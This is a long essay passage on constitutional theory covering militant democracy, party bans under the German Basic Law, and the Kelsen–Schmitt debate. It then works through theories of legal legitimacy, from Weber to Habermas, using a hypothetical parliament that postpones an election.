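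Kelsen replied the same year in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He denied that ordinary judges merely apply rules. In one of the 1929 essays that Jacobson and Schlink include, he had already described a statute as a frame that permits several decisions, and said the judge chooses among them by an act of will. Constitutional judges have more room for choice, but they differ from other judges only in degree, so Schmitt's objection would count against every court. Kelsen also appealed to the principle that nobody should judge their own case, since Schmitt's proposal would have let the president decide whether his own emergency decrees were constitutional.

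Hindenburg's conduct over the next two years supported this second argument, but Kelsen's alternative also had limits. The court he wanted could have examined the quorum rule of 23 March 1933 and the commissioners' votes in the Reichsrat. It would have had no ground for rejecting an amendment that two-thirds had passed correctly, whatever the amendment contained. Such a court could also function only if the government did not interfere with it. In May 1933 the Austrian government, already ruling by decree without parliament, used a decree to disable the constitutional court after several of its judges resigned.

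### Who decides who the enemy is?

Few theorists now share Kelsen's relativism, but Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman reached a similar conclusion without it in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017). They argue that no democratic procedure can decide who belongs to the political community. Suppose citizens vote on whether to exclude a party. Its supporters may be able to prevent their own exclusion if they take part, and if they do not, someone has already excluded them before the vote. A written rule against enemies of democracy does not solve the problem, because people disagree about what democracy requires and someone must still apply the rule to a particular party. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman conclude that the decision always contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness".

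They fear that people in power will use this discretion against ordinary rivals and so undermine democracy themselves, as its enemies would. Baume and Ragazzoni cite West Germany's *Berufsverbot*, which barred people with far-left sympathies from the civil service, as an example of doubtful use.

But they also think voters can draw such boundaries democratically. In February 2020 a majority of Swiss voters extended the country's law against racism to cover discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. I think this is only a partial answer. The people whose speech the law restricted could vote on it, and they can still support a party that promises to repeal it, which they could not do if that party were banned.

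Kelsen's account of courts suggests a better reply. If every judgment involves a choice within a frame set by law, then choice alone does not make a party ban more arbitrary than a tax ruling. Every democracy also decides who belongs to its electorate, as Kelsen noted in discussing age limits and citizenship. The objection is more convincing if it concerns how hard mistakes are to correct. The opposition can campaign to change a tax law that a court has misread, but a wrongful ban on the main opposition party removes the people most likely to correct the error.

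Croce argues in *Democracy* that democracies should be open about whom they exclude. He thinks a constitution should admit that it asks citizens to accept certain values in advance, even if it cannot justify those values further. This is more candid than claiming neutrality, but it concedes much of what Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman set out to show.

### Recent legal arguments against party bans

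Santos Botelho and Garoupa (2023), in *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies*, survey further objections from lawyers that depend less on the theory of democracy. A ban treats voters as unfit to judge the parties. It may also radicalise the party's members or make martyrs of them, and the party can return under another name. Evidence could refute the predictions about members and successor parties, but Kelsen would have objected to a ban even if it worked perfectly.

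In *Against Militant Democracy*, Kouroutakis (2025) argues that bans infringe political rights and leave the law uncertain. He would rely on the electoral system instead, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable and because antidemocratic parties usually have more opponents than supporters. In a two-round election, for instance, a candidate who leads the first round with 35 per cent will lose the second if the other 65 per cent unite behind the runner-up.

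The method fails if the opponents do not unite, and some majoritarian systems would make the danger worse. In July 1932 the Nazis were well ahead of every other party, and single-round district elections would probably have turned their 37 per cent of the vote into a majority of seats, which proportional representation denied them. A government that redesigns the electoral law to keep out a particular party is also open to Schmitt's objection about the equal chance. Countries do not seem to treat electoral rules as a substitute for regulating parties. Santos Botelho and Garoupa compared 37 liberal democracies and found no significant association between the two.

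### Can a majority end elections?

The main reply to Kelsen starts from his own premises. He said that the minority must be able to become the majority at any time. He also observed that people who voted with the majority lose some of their freedom if they change their minds, unless they can find a new majority for the change. A vote to end elections removes both possibilities. It lets today's majority bind every later one, which Kelsen's case for majority rule does not justify. Bastiaan Rijpkema, as summarised in Nitzschner's *Democratising militant democracy?*, therefore defines democracy as self-correction, a continuing process of decisions that citizens can revoke. He considers restrictions justified when something fundamentally threatens that process.

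Vinx (2020) also argues, in *Democratic Equality and Militant Democracy*, that people have a duty to treat others as political equals only if those others are willing to reciprocate. If the duty were unconditional, he says, opponents could exploit our respect for their rights to enslave us. On this view, restricting a party that rejects political equality does not violate its members' political rights.

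Kelsen could accept that a majority acts undemocratically when it abolishes elections, but it does not follow that whoever stops the majority governs democratically. If most citizens no longer want democracy, the people who preserve it must rule without majority consent until enough citizens change their minds.

The reply works better against a party that is still in the minority, but then it depends on a prediction. Vinx's condition concerns what a party is willing to do, and a party that intends to end elections has good reason to hide that intention. Hitler was unusually open about his aims in 1930, but with a more careful party, someone has to infer its intentions before it acts. This again raises Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's question about who decides.

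The principle of self-correction also does not specify how much citizens must be able to correct. Party A kept power by redrawing the districts, without ever cancelling an election. Nitzschner raises the opposite worry, that a country may come to identify democracy with its existing institutions and repress people who want to replace them. Rijpkema accepts that the state could suppress opposition to the institution of voting. A movement that wanted to choose parliament by lot might then face a ban, even if it aimed to give ordinary citizens more power than elections do.

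## Militant democracy: the argument and the legal instruments

Karl Loewenstein thought democracies had to act against fascist parties before anyone had settled such questions. He was a Jewish constitutional lawyer from Munich who left for the United States after the Nazis took power, and he named militant democracy in a two-part article in 1937. While Kelsen had asked what democrats could do without contradicting themselves, Loewenstein asked why fascists did so well under liberal constitutions and which laws had stopped them.

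### Why legal scruple helped fascism

Loewenstein's first article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), treats fascism as a technique for taking power rather than an ideology. The technique relied on stirring up emotion, but it also needed legal cover. A movement that registered as a party could publish, hold meetings and stand for parliament like any other. Its deputies then made parliament unworkable and blamed democracy for the result. The stewards at its meetings grew into a private army, which intimidated opponents and could later support a coup. Governments usually reacted too late, when they already feared that repression would start a civil war.

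Loewenstein blamed "the exaggerated formalism of the rule of law", under which a state treats all parties alike as long as they outwardly follow the rules. His main example was Weimar. After nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, the Reichstag passed a law for the protection of the republic. Bavaria openly defied it, judges weakened it, and parliament weakened it further when renewing it in 1930. The 1932 ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months, and its enforcement depended on state governments that disagreed about it.

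He also thought that delay could make legislation impossible. After the election of September 1930, he wrote, any constitutional amendment against the extremists would have needed the extremists' own votes. (The Nazis and Communists held 184 of 577 seats, just short of a blocking third, but Hugenberg's nationalists had another 41.)

Much of this evidence concerns laws that Germany had but did not enforce, which is a different problem from having too few. Loewenstein partly conceded this when he wrote that the best statutes are "not worth the paper on which they are written" unless people have the will to use them.

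### The comparison with war

Loewenstein had to explain how a democracy could restrict speech and assembly without destroying its own justification. He argued that constitutional rights help people with conflicting interests to reach compromises, and that this works only if they are all loyal to the system, which fascists were not. During the First World War, democracies had suspended constitutional guarantees with few objections and had come through better than the autocracies. Now fascism had declared war on the democracies from within, and he thought they should respond as they would to a siege, by concentrating power in the government and temporarily suspending rights.

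He believed that most people in the remaining democracies still opposed fascism, so he was not asking governments to overrule their voters. His argument therefore did not address Kelsen's hardest case, a majority that no longer wants democracy.

Loewenstein considered at length the objection that the state cannot suppress an idea. Bismarck had banned socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, but the Social Democrats came back. Loewenstein replied that socialism was an idea, while fascism was only a technique, which the law could disable. His reply is convincing for militias and uniforms, but less so for the beliefs that drew people to them. Cliteur and Rijpkema (2012), in *The Foundations of Militant Democracy*, point out that Italian Fascism took ideology fairly seriously and that Loewenstein himself later described Nazism as a political philosophy.

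They also reject the comparison with war. A foreign army attacks a democracy from outside, but a party that wins seats lawfully is part of the democracy, and its members hold the rights in question. Wars usually end with a surrender or a treaty, but no event marks the point at which a domestic movement has stopped being dangerous and the government must give back its powers.

### What the interwar democracies did

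The second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), sorts Europe's legislation into fourteen groups. The table combines the most important.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Dissolution, a ban on re-forming, seizure of property | Czechoslovakia 1933, France 1936 |
| Militias and uniforms | Bans on private armies, unofficial military training and political dress | Belgium 1934, Britain 1936 |
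| Parliament | Loss of seats for banned parties, no by-elections staged for propaganda | Czechoslovakia 1933, Belgium 1937 |
| Speech and press | Penalties for inciting hatred of a group or disparaging democratic institutions | Czechoslovakia 1923 and 1933, Netherlands 1934 |
| Assembly | Penalties for breaking up meetings, police control of provocative marches | Britain 1936 |
| Officials | Bans on joining any party, or on joining antidemocratic ones | Denmark 1932, Netherlands 1934 |
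| Policing | Special political police | Scandinavian countries, Switzerland |

Other groups of laws covered treason, weapons, the glorification of political criminals, subversion in the armed forces and propaganda from abroad. Most of the laws against parties did not define "subversive". The government decided which parties the word covered, and only some countries allowed an appeal to a court. Loewenstein admitted that the line between slander and legitimate criticism was "exceedingly dim", but he welcomed a French press bill under which a person could owe damages for a true statement made maliciously.

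Finland was one of Loewenstein's best cases. Its highest court declared the Communist Party illegal in 1925, but the party re-formed and by 1929 held enough seats to block constitutional reform. In 1930 parliament barred subversive parties from elected bodies and restricted speech, the press and association. When the Lapua movement, a nationalist and partly fascist group, attempted an armed uprising in early 1932, the president used the same laws against it. Parliament then banned party armies and political uniforms, and Finland remained a democracy. But the Lapua movement, which wanted the 1930 laws used against its rivals, had itself pushed them through by intimidation, as Loewenstein acknowledged.

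Czechoslovakia had the most thorough legislation. A statute of October 1933 let the government dissolve any party it considered likely to endanger the republic's unity or democratic form. Membership was sufficient evidence of guilt, although the Supreme Administrative Court could review the dissolution. After the government banned their party, German nationalists regrouped under Konrad Henlein and in 1935 won 44 seats, one fewer than the leading Czech party. Loewenstein still considered the law a success, because Henlein's party obeyed it and formed no militia. But in 1938 Germany took the border regions where most of Henlein's voters lived, with British and French consent, which no law on parties could have prevented.

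Estonia is the most troubling of Loewenstein's examples. A movement that he compared to the Nazis had campaigned successfully for a constitution with a powerful president. In March 1934 the head of government, Konstantin Päts, used the new powers to suppress the movement. Loewenstein called this the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods and expected the emergency to be brief. Päts later banned the other parties too, and free party competition did not return before the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

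Loewenstein knew this could happen because he had watched it in Austria. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss had outlawed Nazis and Communists in 1933, and in February 1934 he crushed the Social Democrats, who were loyal to the constitution. Of the four countries Loewenstein described in detail, two had one-party governments by the time he wrote.

### Emergency laws and eternity clauses

Neither of Loewenstein's 1937 articles proposes an eternity clause, which no majority may amend, though writers sometimes treat such clauses as part of his programme. After writing that constitutions "have to be stiffened and hardened" against movements that want to destroy them, he defends suspending rights and governing through enabling legislation, although the phrase may sound like a call for unamendable provisions.

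An eternity clause restricts the government of the day, while emergency legislation gives it more freedom from the constitution. Loewenstein praised Czechoslovakia's courts for not being "over-legalistic" about government by decree. He also approved of the country's 1936 defence act, while admitting that it would normally have required a constitutional amendment. A strictly enforced eternity clause might have blocked some of the measures he admired.

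Eternity clauses existed before Loewenstein (France barred amendments to its republican form of government in 1884), but they became common only after the Second World War. *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* (Ginsburg and Huq 2018) describes postwar European constitutions as full of emergency clauses, unamendable provisions and party bans. Of these three devices, only unamendable provisions have no model in Loewenstein's catalogue, though people easily credit all three to him because they arrived together.

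### The defensive articles of the German constitution

West Germany's founders made their defences permanent and gave most of the decisions to a court. Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the 1949 constitution, is an eternity clause. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy, the separation of powers and the legislature's duty to respect the constitution.

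Article 79 also changed the voting rule. An amendment needs two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The Enabling Act's 444 votes would still have met the Bundestag threshold, since two-thirds of 647 is 432. But if the Centre's 72 deputies had voted no, the remaining 372 votes would have fallen short. Excluding the Communists could not have taken away the Centre's power to block the Act, because an absent member now has the same effect as a vote against.

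Even with enough votes, the Act would have been void for its content, because it let the government pass laws that violated the constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court can annul an amendment that violates Article 79(3), but it has never done so. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause also limits Article 146, under which the German people may replace the Basic Law with a new constitution.

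Several other articles restrict people and organisations:

- Article 9(2) prohibits associations that break the criminal law or work against the constitutional order or international understanding. An interior minister issues the ban, and the association can challenge it in the administrative courts.
- Under Article 18, anyone who abuses certain rights, such as freedom of the press or assembly, to fight the free democratic basic order can forfeit them. Only the Constitutional Court can order this. It has received four applications and granted none.
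- Article 21(2) allows the Court to ban parties, and Article 21(3) allows it to cut off their public money.
- Article 20(4), added in 1968, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

The right of resistance is hard to invoke in court. While the courts still work, another remedy is usually available, and after a successful coup, the new regime's judges are unlikely to recognise the right. It may matter more to officials deciding whether to obey. In 1933 many of them thought that the appearance of legality obliged them to obey, but under Article 20(4), obedience is not always a duty.

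### How a party ban works

The Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government can apply to have a party banned, and a state government can do so if the party operates only in that state. None of them can dissolve the party themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings for the prohibition of a political party* explains that this leaves the decision to an independent court that applies only constitutional standards. A party is therefore better protected than an ordinary association, which a minister can ban.

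The Court first examines the application on paper and dismisses it if it is inadmissible or lacks sufficient evidence. If the case goes ahead, the applicant has to show that the party is trying to weaken or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the state's survival. The party must pursue its aims in an actively aggressive way, not merely spread hostile ideas, and there must be specific signs that it could achieve them.

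A ban, like any other decision against the party, requires the votes of two-thirds of the panel hearing the case, which means six of its eight judges. If they agree, the Court declares the party unconstitutional, dissolves it and prohibits substitute organisations. It can also confiscate the party's assets for public-benefit purposes. The Court has banned two parties, both in the 1950s.

Under the Federal Elections Act, Bundestag deputies lose their seats if they belonged to a banned party at any time between the application for the ban and the judgment, so they cannot save their seats by resigning once the case has begun. Seats that the party won through its lists stay empty, and constituencies that had elected one of its members vote again.

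These rules can change who governs. If a banned party held 20 list seats in a parliament of 100, a coalition with 41 seats, previously a minority, would have a majority of the remaining 80. The exclusion of the Communists in March 1933 had a similar effect. The German procedure differs in that a court must hear the party first and publish its reasons, but it still gives the same kind of advantage to the party's rivals, some of whom may have applied for the ban.

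Since 2017 the Court has also been able to exclude a party from state funding and the related tax benefits. The procedure is similar, but the applicant does not have to show that the party could succeed, so the Court can exclude parties too weak to ban. The exclusion lasts six years unless one of the applicants obtains an extension, whereas a ban has no end date.

### Does militant democracy license repression?

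Ginsburg and Huq object that most of Loewenstein's techniques rely on the government to use them only against real enemies of democracy. They cite France's emergency powers after the Paris attacks, under which the authorities shut down or closely monitored many mosques and Islamic associations. They also fear that giving a majority the power to restrain its opponents will make losing an election more dangerous, and therefore politics more bitter.

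Their examples mainly concern security measures and restrictions on religious minorities, so they are stronger evidence against powers that ministers exercise alone than against party bans ordered by a court. Loewenstein had no good answer to that danger. He wanted "liberal-minded men" to apply disciplined authority and remain responsible to the people, but Päts's government shows how little such an expectation can guarantee.

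George van den Bergh, a Dutch constitutional lawyer, offered a narrower justification in his inaugural lecture at Amsterdam in 1936. He set violent parties aside, because any state may enforce its laws against them. The difficult case was a party that intended to win a majority and then abolish democracy by lawful means. Van den Bergh had once believed, like Kelsen, that a democracy must treat every political conviction alike. He came to make one exception, for the aim of abolishing democracy, because citizens who regret a tax or a school reform can revoke it, but citizens who have abolished democracy have no lawful way to bring it back.

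Rijpkema's account of democracy as self-correction, on which some of Kelsen's critics rely, comes from this lecture. In *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein*, he compares Van den Bergh with Milan Markovitch, who argued in France in 1933 that people may lawfully undo any political arrangement but may not take a step that would prevent them from doing so again. Van den Bergh also suggested that parties should have to accept certain basic moral principles before taking part in politics. Rijpkema considers the argument from self-correction more original and fruitful than this suggestion. It is also safer for dissenters, since a state that tested parties' morals could exclude far more dissenters from politics.

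Democracies often make irreversible decisions, such as going to war or demolishing old cities. Van den Bergh's argument can allow for these because later voters can still replace the people responsible and decide what to do next. Abolishing democracy is different because it removes the means of responding to every other mistake.

Van den Bergh answers the charge of repression by allowing bans only on parties that aim to stop later voters from repealing their laws. A party may want harsh or foolish laws. This restriction protects parties from an honest government, but a dishonest one can accuse its rivals of secretly holding the forbidden aim. The argument also fits awkwardly with indefinite bans. German law gives later majorities no ordinary procedure for lifting a ban, and the 1956 ban on the Communist Party still stands. A defender can reply that a banned party's voters keep their other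 political rights and can support a new party with different aims. Even so, the six-year limit on funding exclusions seems closer to Van den Bergh's principle.

In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the American political theorist Alexander Kirshner argues that even antidemocrats have a legitimate interest in taking part in politics. He believes the state may restrict them to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, but not to make politics more liberal or better behaved. Unlike Vinx, he thinks that even a justified restriction deprives people who reject political equality of something they were entitled to, and that those who impose it must take responsibility for the loss and help restore normal politics.

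Kirshner therefore answers the charge of repression by limiting what the state may do and for how long. With these limits, the state may act too late, because a party can respect everyone's political rights while in opposition and begin to violate them only when it controls the police.

Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance is better known than either theory, although he confined it to a note in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates even the intolerant, they may destroy both the tolerant and tolerance itself. Popper called suppression most unwise as long as argument and public opinion can keep the intolerant in check, though people often quote him as giving general permission to silence them. He claimed a right to use force because the intolerant may refuse to argue and may teach their followers to answer arguments with violence.

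Popper answers the charge of repression by requiring the state to try persuasion first. His test is less precise than Van den Bergh's, because political opponents regularly accuse each other of refusing to listen to reason, and he does not say who should judge. Rijpkema also finds Popper's solution unsatisfactory. It works best against movements that have turned to violence, to which the criminal law already applies.

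Suppose a party campaigns peacefully for a law ending elections and debates anyone who disagrees. Van den Bergh's principle would permit a ban because of the party's aim. Popper would keep arguing as long as public opinion could contain the party, and Kirshner would ask whether it threatened anyone's rights yet. German law combines these concerns. Article 21(2) starts with the party's aims or its supporters' behaviour, which is close to Van den Bergh's principle, but the Court also requires aggressive conduct and some possibility of success before it bans a party.

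## Can legality alone make power legitimate?

A government that bans an antidemocratic party and a government that abolishes elections can both act under rules made by the correct procedure. If procedure alone made power legitimate, both would have an equally good claim to obedience. Few theorists have accepted that conclusion, but those who reject it disagree about what else legitimacy requires.

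Suppose a parliament has nine months left in its five-year term, and the governing party expects to lose the next election. The constitution lets parliament set the length of its term by ordinary statute. The governing party uses its majority to extend the current term by two years, arguing that foreign interference has made a safe election impossible. Parliament debates and passes the bill, the president signs it, and the official gazette publishes it. A court that examined only the procedure would find nothing wrong.

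Postponing an election is not always an abuse. The British Parliament elected in 1935 extended its own term one year at a time during the Second World War, with the support of the main parties, and sat until 1945. A useful theory of legitimacy should therefore explain how the British statutes differ from the one in the example.

### Weber's legal-rational authority

Max Weber, who died in 1920, asked why people usually obey a ruler without being forced. Some obey out of tradition, and some because they believe a leader has extraordinary gifts. In modern states, he thought, people mostly obey because they believe officials hold their posts under enacted rules and act within them. Weber called this legal-rational authority, and by legitimacy he meant the belief itself.

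On Weber's account, the postponement is legitimate if officials and citizens accept that parliament enacted it correctly. The election office will then stop printing ballots, and the police will treat anyone who tries to hold a vote as a lawbreaker. Weber can explain why German judges kept working after the Enabling Act, but he gives no reason why they should have. He thought reason could not prove ultimate values, so he did not try to turn belief in a law's legality into a justification for it.

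Weber tried to explain the belief by pointing out that legal scholars had worked the rules into a consistent system, that statutes were general, and that judges and officials applied them predictably. In *Law and Morality*, two lectures at Harvard, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1986) replies that each of these features makes power rightful only if we add a moral premise that Weber left out. Predictability is valuable, but it can conflict with a fair distribution of opportunities. General rules leave people free to pursue their own interests, but this justifies the rules to everyone only if everyone has a comparable chance in the market. A consistent system may still express principles that people have good reason to reject. Habermas adds that nineteenth-century workers did not regard the states closest to Weber's model as legitimate, though the classes that gained from those states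 may have.

Schmitt instead responded to the same gap by looking for authority outside the statutes, because he thought legality had lost its old justification. German legal tradition made this easier. As Jacobson and Schlink explain, German lawyers had long thought of the constitution as limiting a state that already existed, whereas Americans thought of it as creating the state. In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt argued that legal norms apply only in normal conditions, so somebody has to decide whether conditions are normal. In his view, whoever can in fact suspend the law to restore order is sovereign, even if no law gives them that power.

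The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. A legal system can name the person or body that decides how its rules apply, so the need for a final decision does not prove that anyone stands above the law. Many democracies also seem to have nobody who could suspend the law altogether, yet they still have a legal order.

In this example, Schmitt could say that the governing party had destroyed the equal chance and lost its claim to obedience. But suppose the president then sends troops to dissolve parliament, and the governing party calls on the police to defend it. In a divided society, Schmitt's sovereign must side with one group's idea of normality against another's, and Schmitt gives the losing group no reason to regard the result as rightful.

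### Luhmann: how procedures make people give up

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought Weber had looked for too much agreement. In *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through Procedure", 1969), he argued that a procedure works even if the losers never agree with the result. People enter a court case or an election without knowing how it will end. To take part, they have to state their grievance in the terms the procedure allows, and this turns a public cause into one party's claim. By the time an opponent loses, Habermas reports, the procedure has left them "isolated as an individual and depoliticized". They may still feel wronged, but they can no longer assume that others will support them.

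Suppose the opposition sues over the postponed election. Lawyers spend months arguing about whether it has standing and what "term" means. The judges then rule against it, and many of its supporters go home. On Luhmann's account, the procedure has succeeded once people accept the decision as binding, even if the judges had decided the outcome beforehand. Luhmann was not judging whether such a statute is rightful.

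His theory also suggests why postponing an election is risky for a government. Elections make defeat bearable, partly because the losers can try again on a known date, so a government that removes the date loses one of its best ways to contain discontent.

Luhmann thought legal reasoning mainly makes decisions less surprising and lets lawyers believe they are not deciding arbitrarily. Habermas objects that lawyers also use legal reasoning to attack the courts, by showing that a judgment rests on prejudice or an unacknowledged interest. Such criticism has a point only if people take seriously the judges' promise to decide on good reasons.

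### Heller's ethical principles

Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic constitutional lawyer who died in exile in 1933, wanted a standard that lawyers could use from within the law. In the 1920s he had defined statutes as the norms that the people's legislature enacts. His unfinished *Staatslehre* ("Theory of the State", 1934) explains what gives such norms their authority. Heller distinguished legal rules from the ethical principles behind them, such as equality. A principle is too vague to settle a tax bill or a property dispute, so someone with power has to turn it into definite rules. Citizens have reason to accept those rules as binding if they can see them as an attempt to realise principles they share. Heller thought that rulers need this acceptance because power that nobody considers justified does not last.

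In a democracy, parliament's decisions deserve respect partly because voters can replace its members. Postponing the election suspends that power, so an election official can criticise the postponement by appealing to a principle that parliament's authority depends on. But the governing party can answer that an election under foreign interference would not be equal either. Heller also recognised a moral but not a legal right to resist an unjust law, so an official who refuses to cancel the election acts at her own risk.

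The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus compared Schmitt, Kelsen and Heller in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1997), which takes its title from Schmitt's book. He considers Schmitt's challenge to liberal legality serious, although he thinks Schmitt's jurisprudence disposed him to support the Nazis. He finds Kelsen's answer inadequate. Besides defending democratic neutrality, Kelsen held that a norm's legal validity depends only on whether a higher norm authorised it. A lawyer who follows this theory can say that the postponement is valid but cannot, as a lawyer, say whether it deserves obedience. Dyzenhaus prefers Heller because Heller connects the authority of law to democratic values that judges can defend openly.

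Kelsen deliberately separated the question of whether a law is valid from the question of whether it deserves obedience. On his view, an official cannot excuse herself by saying that the law left her no choice. This is a fair reply, but many German officials in 1933 did treat validity as a reason to obey. Heller's approach might not have changed their conduct much either. Principles protect democracy only if the people applying them are democrats, and many Weimar judges would have appealed to the nation or to order instead.

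### Radbruch's formula

After 1945, Gustav Radbruch, a former Weimar justice minister, faced the question of which Nazi statutes had ever been law. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, Radbruch (1946) discusses Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who had informed on a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death. After the war, another court convicted Puttfarken as an accomplice to murder, which implied that Göttig's judges were murderers.

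Radbruch thought that law should serve the public benefit, legal certainty and justice. He ranked public benefit last. Certainty is itself part of justice, because people need to know which rules apply and to have them applied consistently, so even a bad statute has some value. He therefore held that an enacted statute normally prevails over justice. He made two exceptions, which lawyers call the intolerability test and the denial test:

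- A statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable.
- A statute is not law at all when its makers did not even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality.

A two-year postponement is unjust, but probably not intolerable compared with the laws Radbruch had in mind. The denial test is more promising. His examples of enactments that were never law include those by which the Nazi Party claimed the whole state, although any party represents only part of it. A government that cancels an election simply to stay in power does something similar. Radbruch had already warned in *Five Minutes of Legal Philosophy* (1945) of rulers who present their private benefit as a public one. But the government in the example claims to be protecting the vote, and somebody would have to prove that it is lying.

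Radbruch saw the danger to legal certainty, so he reserved the power to strike down statutes for a higher court or the legislature rather than giving it to every judge. In the example, the party that postponed the election controls the legislature, and in two more years it may have appointed the higher court. The formula is therefore easiest to use after a regime has fallen. German courts relied on it in the 1990s when they convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape.

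Radbruch also claimed that positivism, with its maxim that "a law is a law", had left German lawyers defenceless. This fits poorly with how the leading Weimar theorists behaved. Anschütz and Kelsen, both positivists, defended the republic, while Schmitt, who attacked positivism, joined the Nazis. The claim also gave Nazi judges a possible defence, since Radbruch conceded that a judge who recognised only enacted law might not have intended to pervert the law.

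### Fuller's inner morality of law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that law has moral requirements whatever it commands. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he set out eight principles: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should act on them as announced. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, explains that Fuller believed these principles make injustice harder to commit and also matter morally in themselves. A ruler who follows them treats people as responsible agents who can understand a rule and plan their lives by it.

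Fuller's principles give some grounds for criticising the postponement. Voters chose the parliament for five years, and the statute lengthens that mandate after the vote. It also deals with a single election, so it is hardly general. But a governing party could avoid both objections by passing a law, early in its term, that let every later parliament sit for ten years. Such a law would be clear, general and prospective, and it would do more harm to democracy than the two-year delay.

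The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that even poisoning has principles of good practice. The comparison is a little unfair, since secret or retroactive laws wrong people in a way that clumsy poisoning does not. His objection still applies here, because a government can follow all eight principles while making itself very hard to remove.

### Habermas: procedures open to moral argument

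Habermas held that legality can make power legitimate under certain conditions. A medieval king could issue decrees, but they took their authority from a sacred law that he could not change. Modern law has no such basis. A legislature can change any ordinary law, so people can ask why they should respect rules that a new majority may replace next year. Hobbes let the sovereign use law as a tool and put nothing in place of its sacred basis. Kant derived law so completely from morality that legislators had little left to decide. Habermas wanted something in law that rulers could not change at will, and he thought he had found it in the practice of giving reasons.

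Legal procedures require reasons. A court hears both sides, decides who has to prove what, and justifies its judgment. Constitutional principles such as equal treatment are moral as well as legal, so a lawyer can make a moral argument as part of a legal one. Habermas concludes that legality produces legitimacy, meaning rightful power, to the extent that the procedures for making and applying law are open to moral arguments.

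Moral argument would not be enough by itself. It may never reach a conclusion, people may not act on the conclusion it does reach, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the participants argued impartially. Law provides deadlines and sanctions, and outsiders can check whether a court or parliament followed the rules. But moral argument can show that a decision was wrong even though everyone followed the rules.

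Habermas developed this account in his book *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) and summarised it in a 1999 article of the same title. He argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a reasoned discussion. The participants must be sincere, have equal rights to speak, and be free from any pressure except that of the better argument. No country can hold that discussion among all its citizens, so a democracy approximates it by combining public deliberation with a way of deciding, usually majority vote, and with legal rules on who takes part and when debate ends. Habermas also allows for fair bargaining, since he regards compromise as the core of politics. If these procedures work, citizens can presume that the outcome is reasonable, though later arguments may show that it was not.

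Much of the deliberation takes place outside parliament. Associations, newspapers and ordinary citizens notice problems and argue about them, parliament and the courts turn some of the results into decisions, and the administration carries them out. *Habermas’s Case for Democracy* (2026) stresses that reasons have to pass from the public to the government. On its reading, legitimacy depends less on how many people take part than on whether good reasons emerge and influence the people who decide.

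By this standard, the majority vote in the example does little to show that the delay is legitimate. It matters more whether the opposition and independent experts could question the evidence of interference, and whether the government considered less drastic remedies, such as paper ballots and foreign observers. The British extensions meet the standard better because the main parties supported them and Parliament had to justify each one again after a year. Even people who expected to win the next election could accept a delay on those terms, but not one meant to keep them out of office.

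The postponement also weakens the legitimacy of every law that parliament passes during the extra two years, because citizens can still argue but have lost the scheduled election at which their arguments could have ended the government's majority.

### Why private and public autonomy need each other

Habermas argues that private and public autonomy presuppose each other. Private autonomy is the legally protected freedom to live as one chooses, and public autonomy is the freedom of citizens to make their own laws together. Liberals have usually put private autonomy first, while republicans have given priority to public autonomy.

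Public autonomy needs private autonomy because citizens can govern themselves by law only if they are legal persons with enforceable rights. Without such rights, they could not securely vote or criticise the government. Habermas argues that complex modern societies have no workable alternative to law for coordinating people who disagree about religion and morals, and that modern law is made up of individual rights. He does not rely here on a natural right to liberty.

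Private autonomy needs public autonomy because people have to interpret rights. Equal treatment means treating like cases alike, but somebody has to decide which cases are alike. Laws that barred women from night work, for example, counted as protection until women argued publicly that these laws also kept them out of better-paid jobs. Legislators and judges cannot know what equality requires if the people affected have no chance to explain their situation.

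This lets Habermas answer a government that defends the postponement by saying that citizens keep all their private rights and only the vote has to wait. For two years, the same people would decide what those rights mean, and nobody could vote them out for deciding badly. Habermas can also explain, without appealing to values from outside democracy, why a majority may not abolish basic rights. Doing so would destroy the conditions under which the majority's own decisions deserve respect.

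The argument for private autonomy does not show that legal rights depend on democracy. Habermas accepts that a legal order needs bearers of rights, "whichever right these may be", and several authoritarian states have reliably enforced contracts and protected property without free elections. His claim must therefore be about what would justify those rights to the people who hold them, and a government that cares only about stability can ignore it.

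### When the government controls the debate

Habermas's first book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), described how discussion in eighteenth-century clubs, coffeehouses and newspapers gave way to commercial and manipulative mass media. He later thought he had been too pessimistic, but he still acknowledged that power often works differently in practice from how his model describes it. In his lectures, he claimed to offer only a critical standard for judging how a constitution works.

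A government can exploit this weakness before it touches the electoral law. Suppose its allies buy the main television stations a year before the postponement, and the regulator withdraws other broadcasters' licences on technical grounds. Stories about foreign interference then fill the news, and polls show most voters favour a delay. Parliament holds hearings and responds to public opinion as Habermas would wish, but the government did much to produce that opinion.

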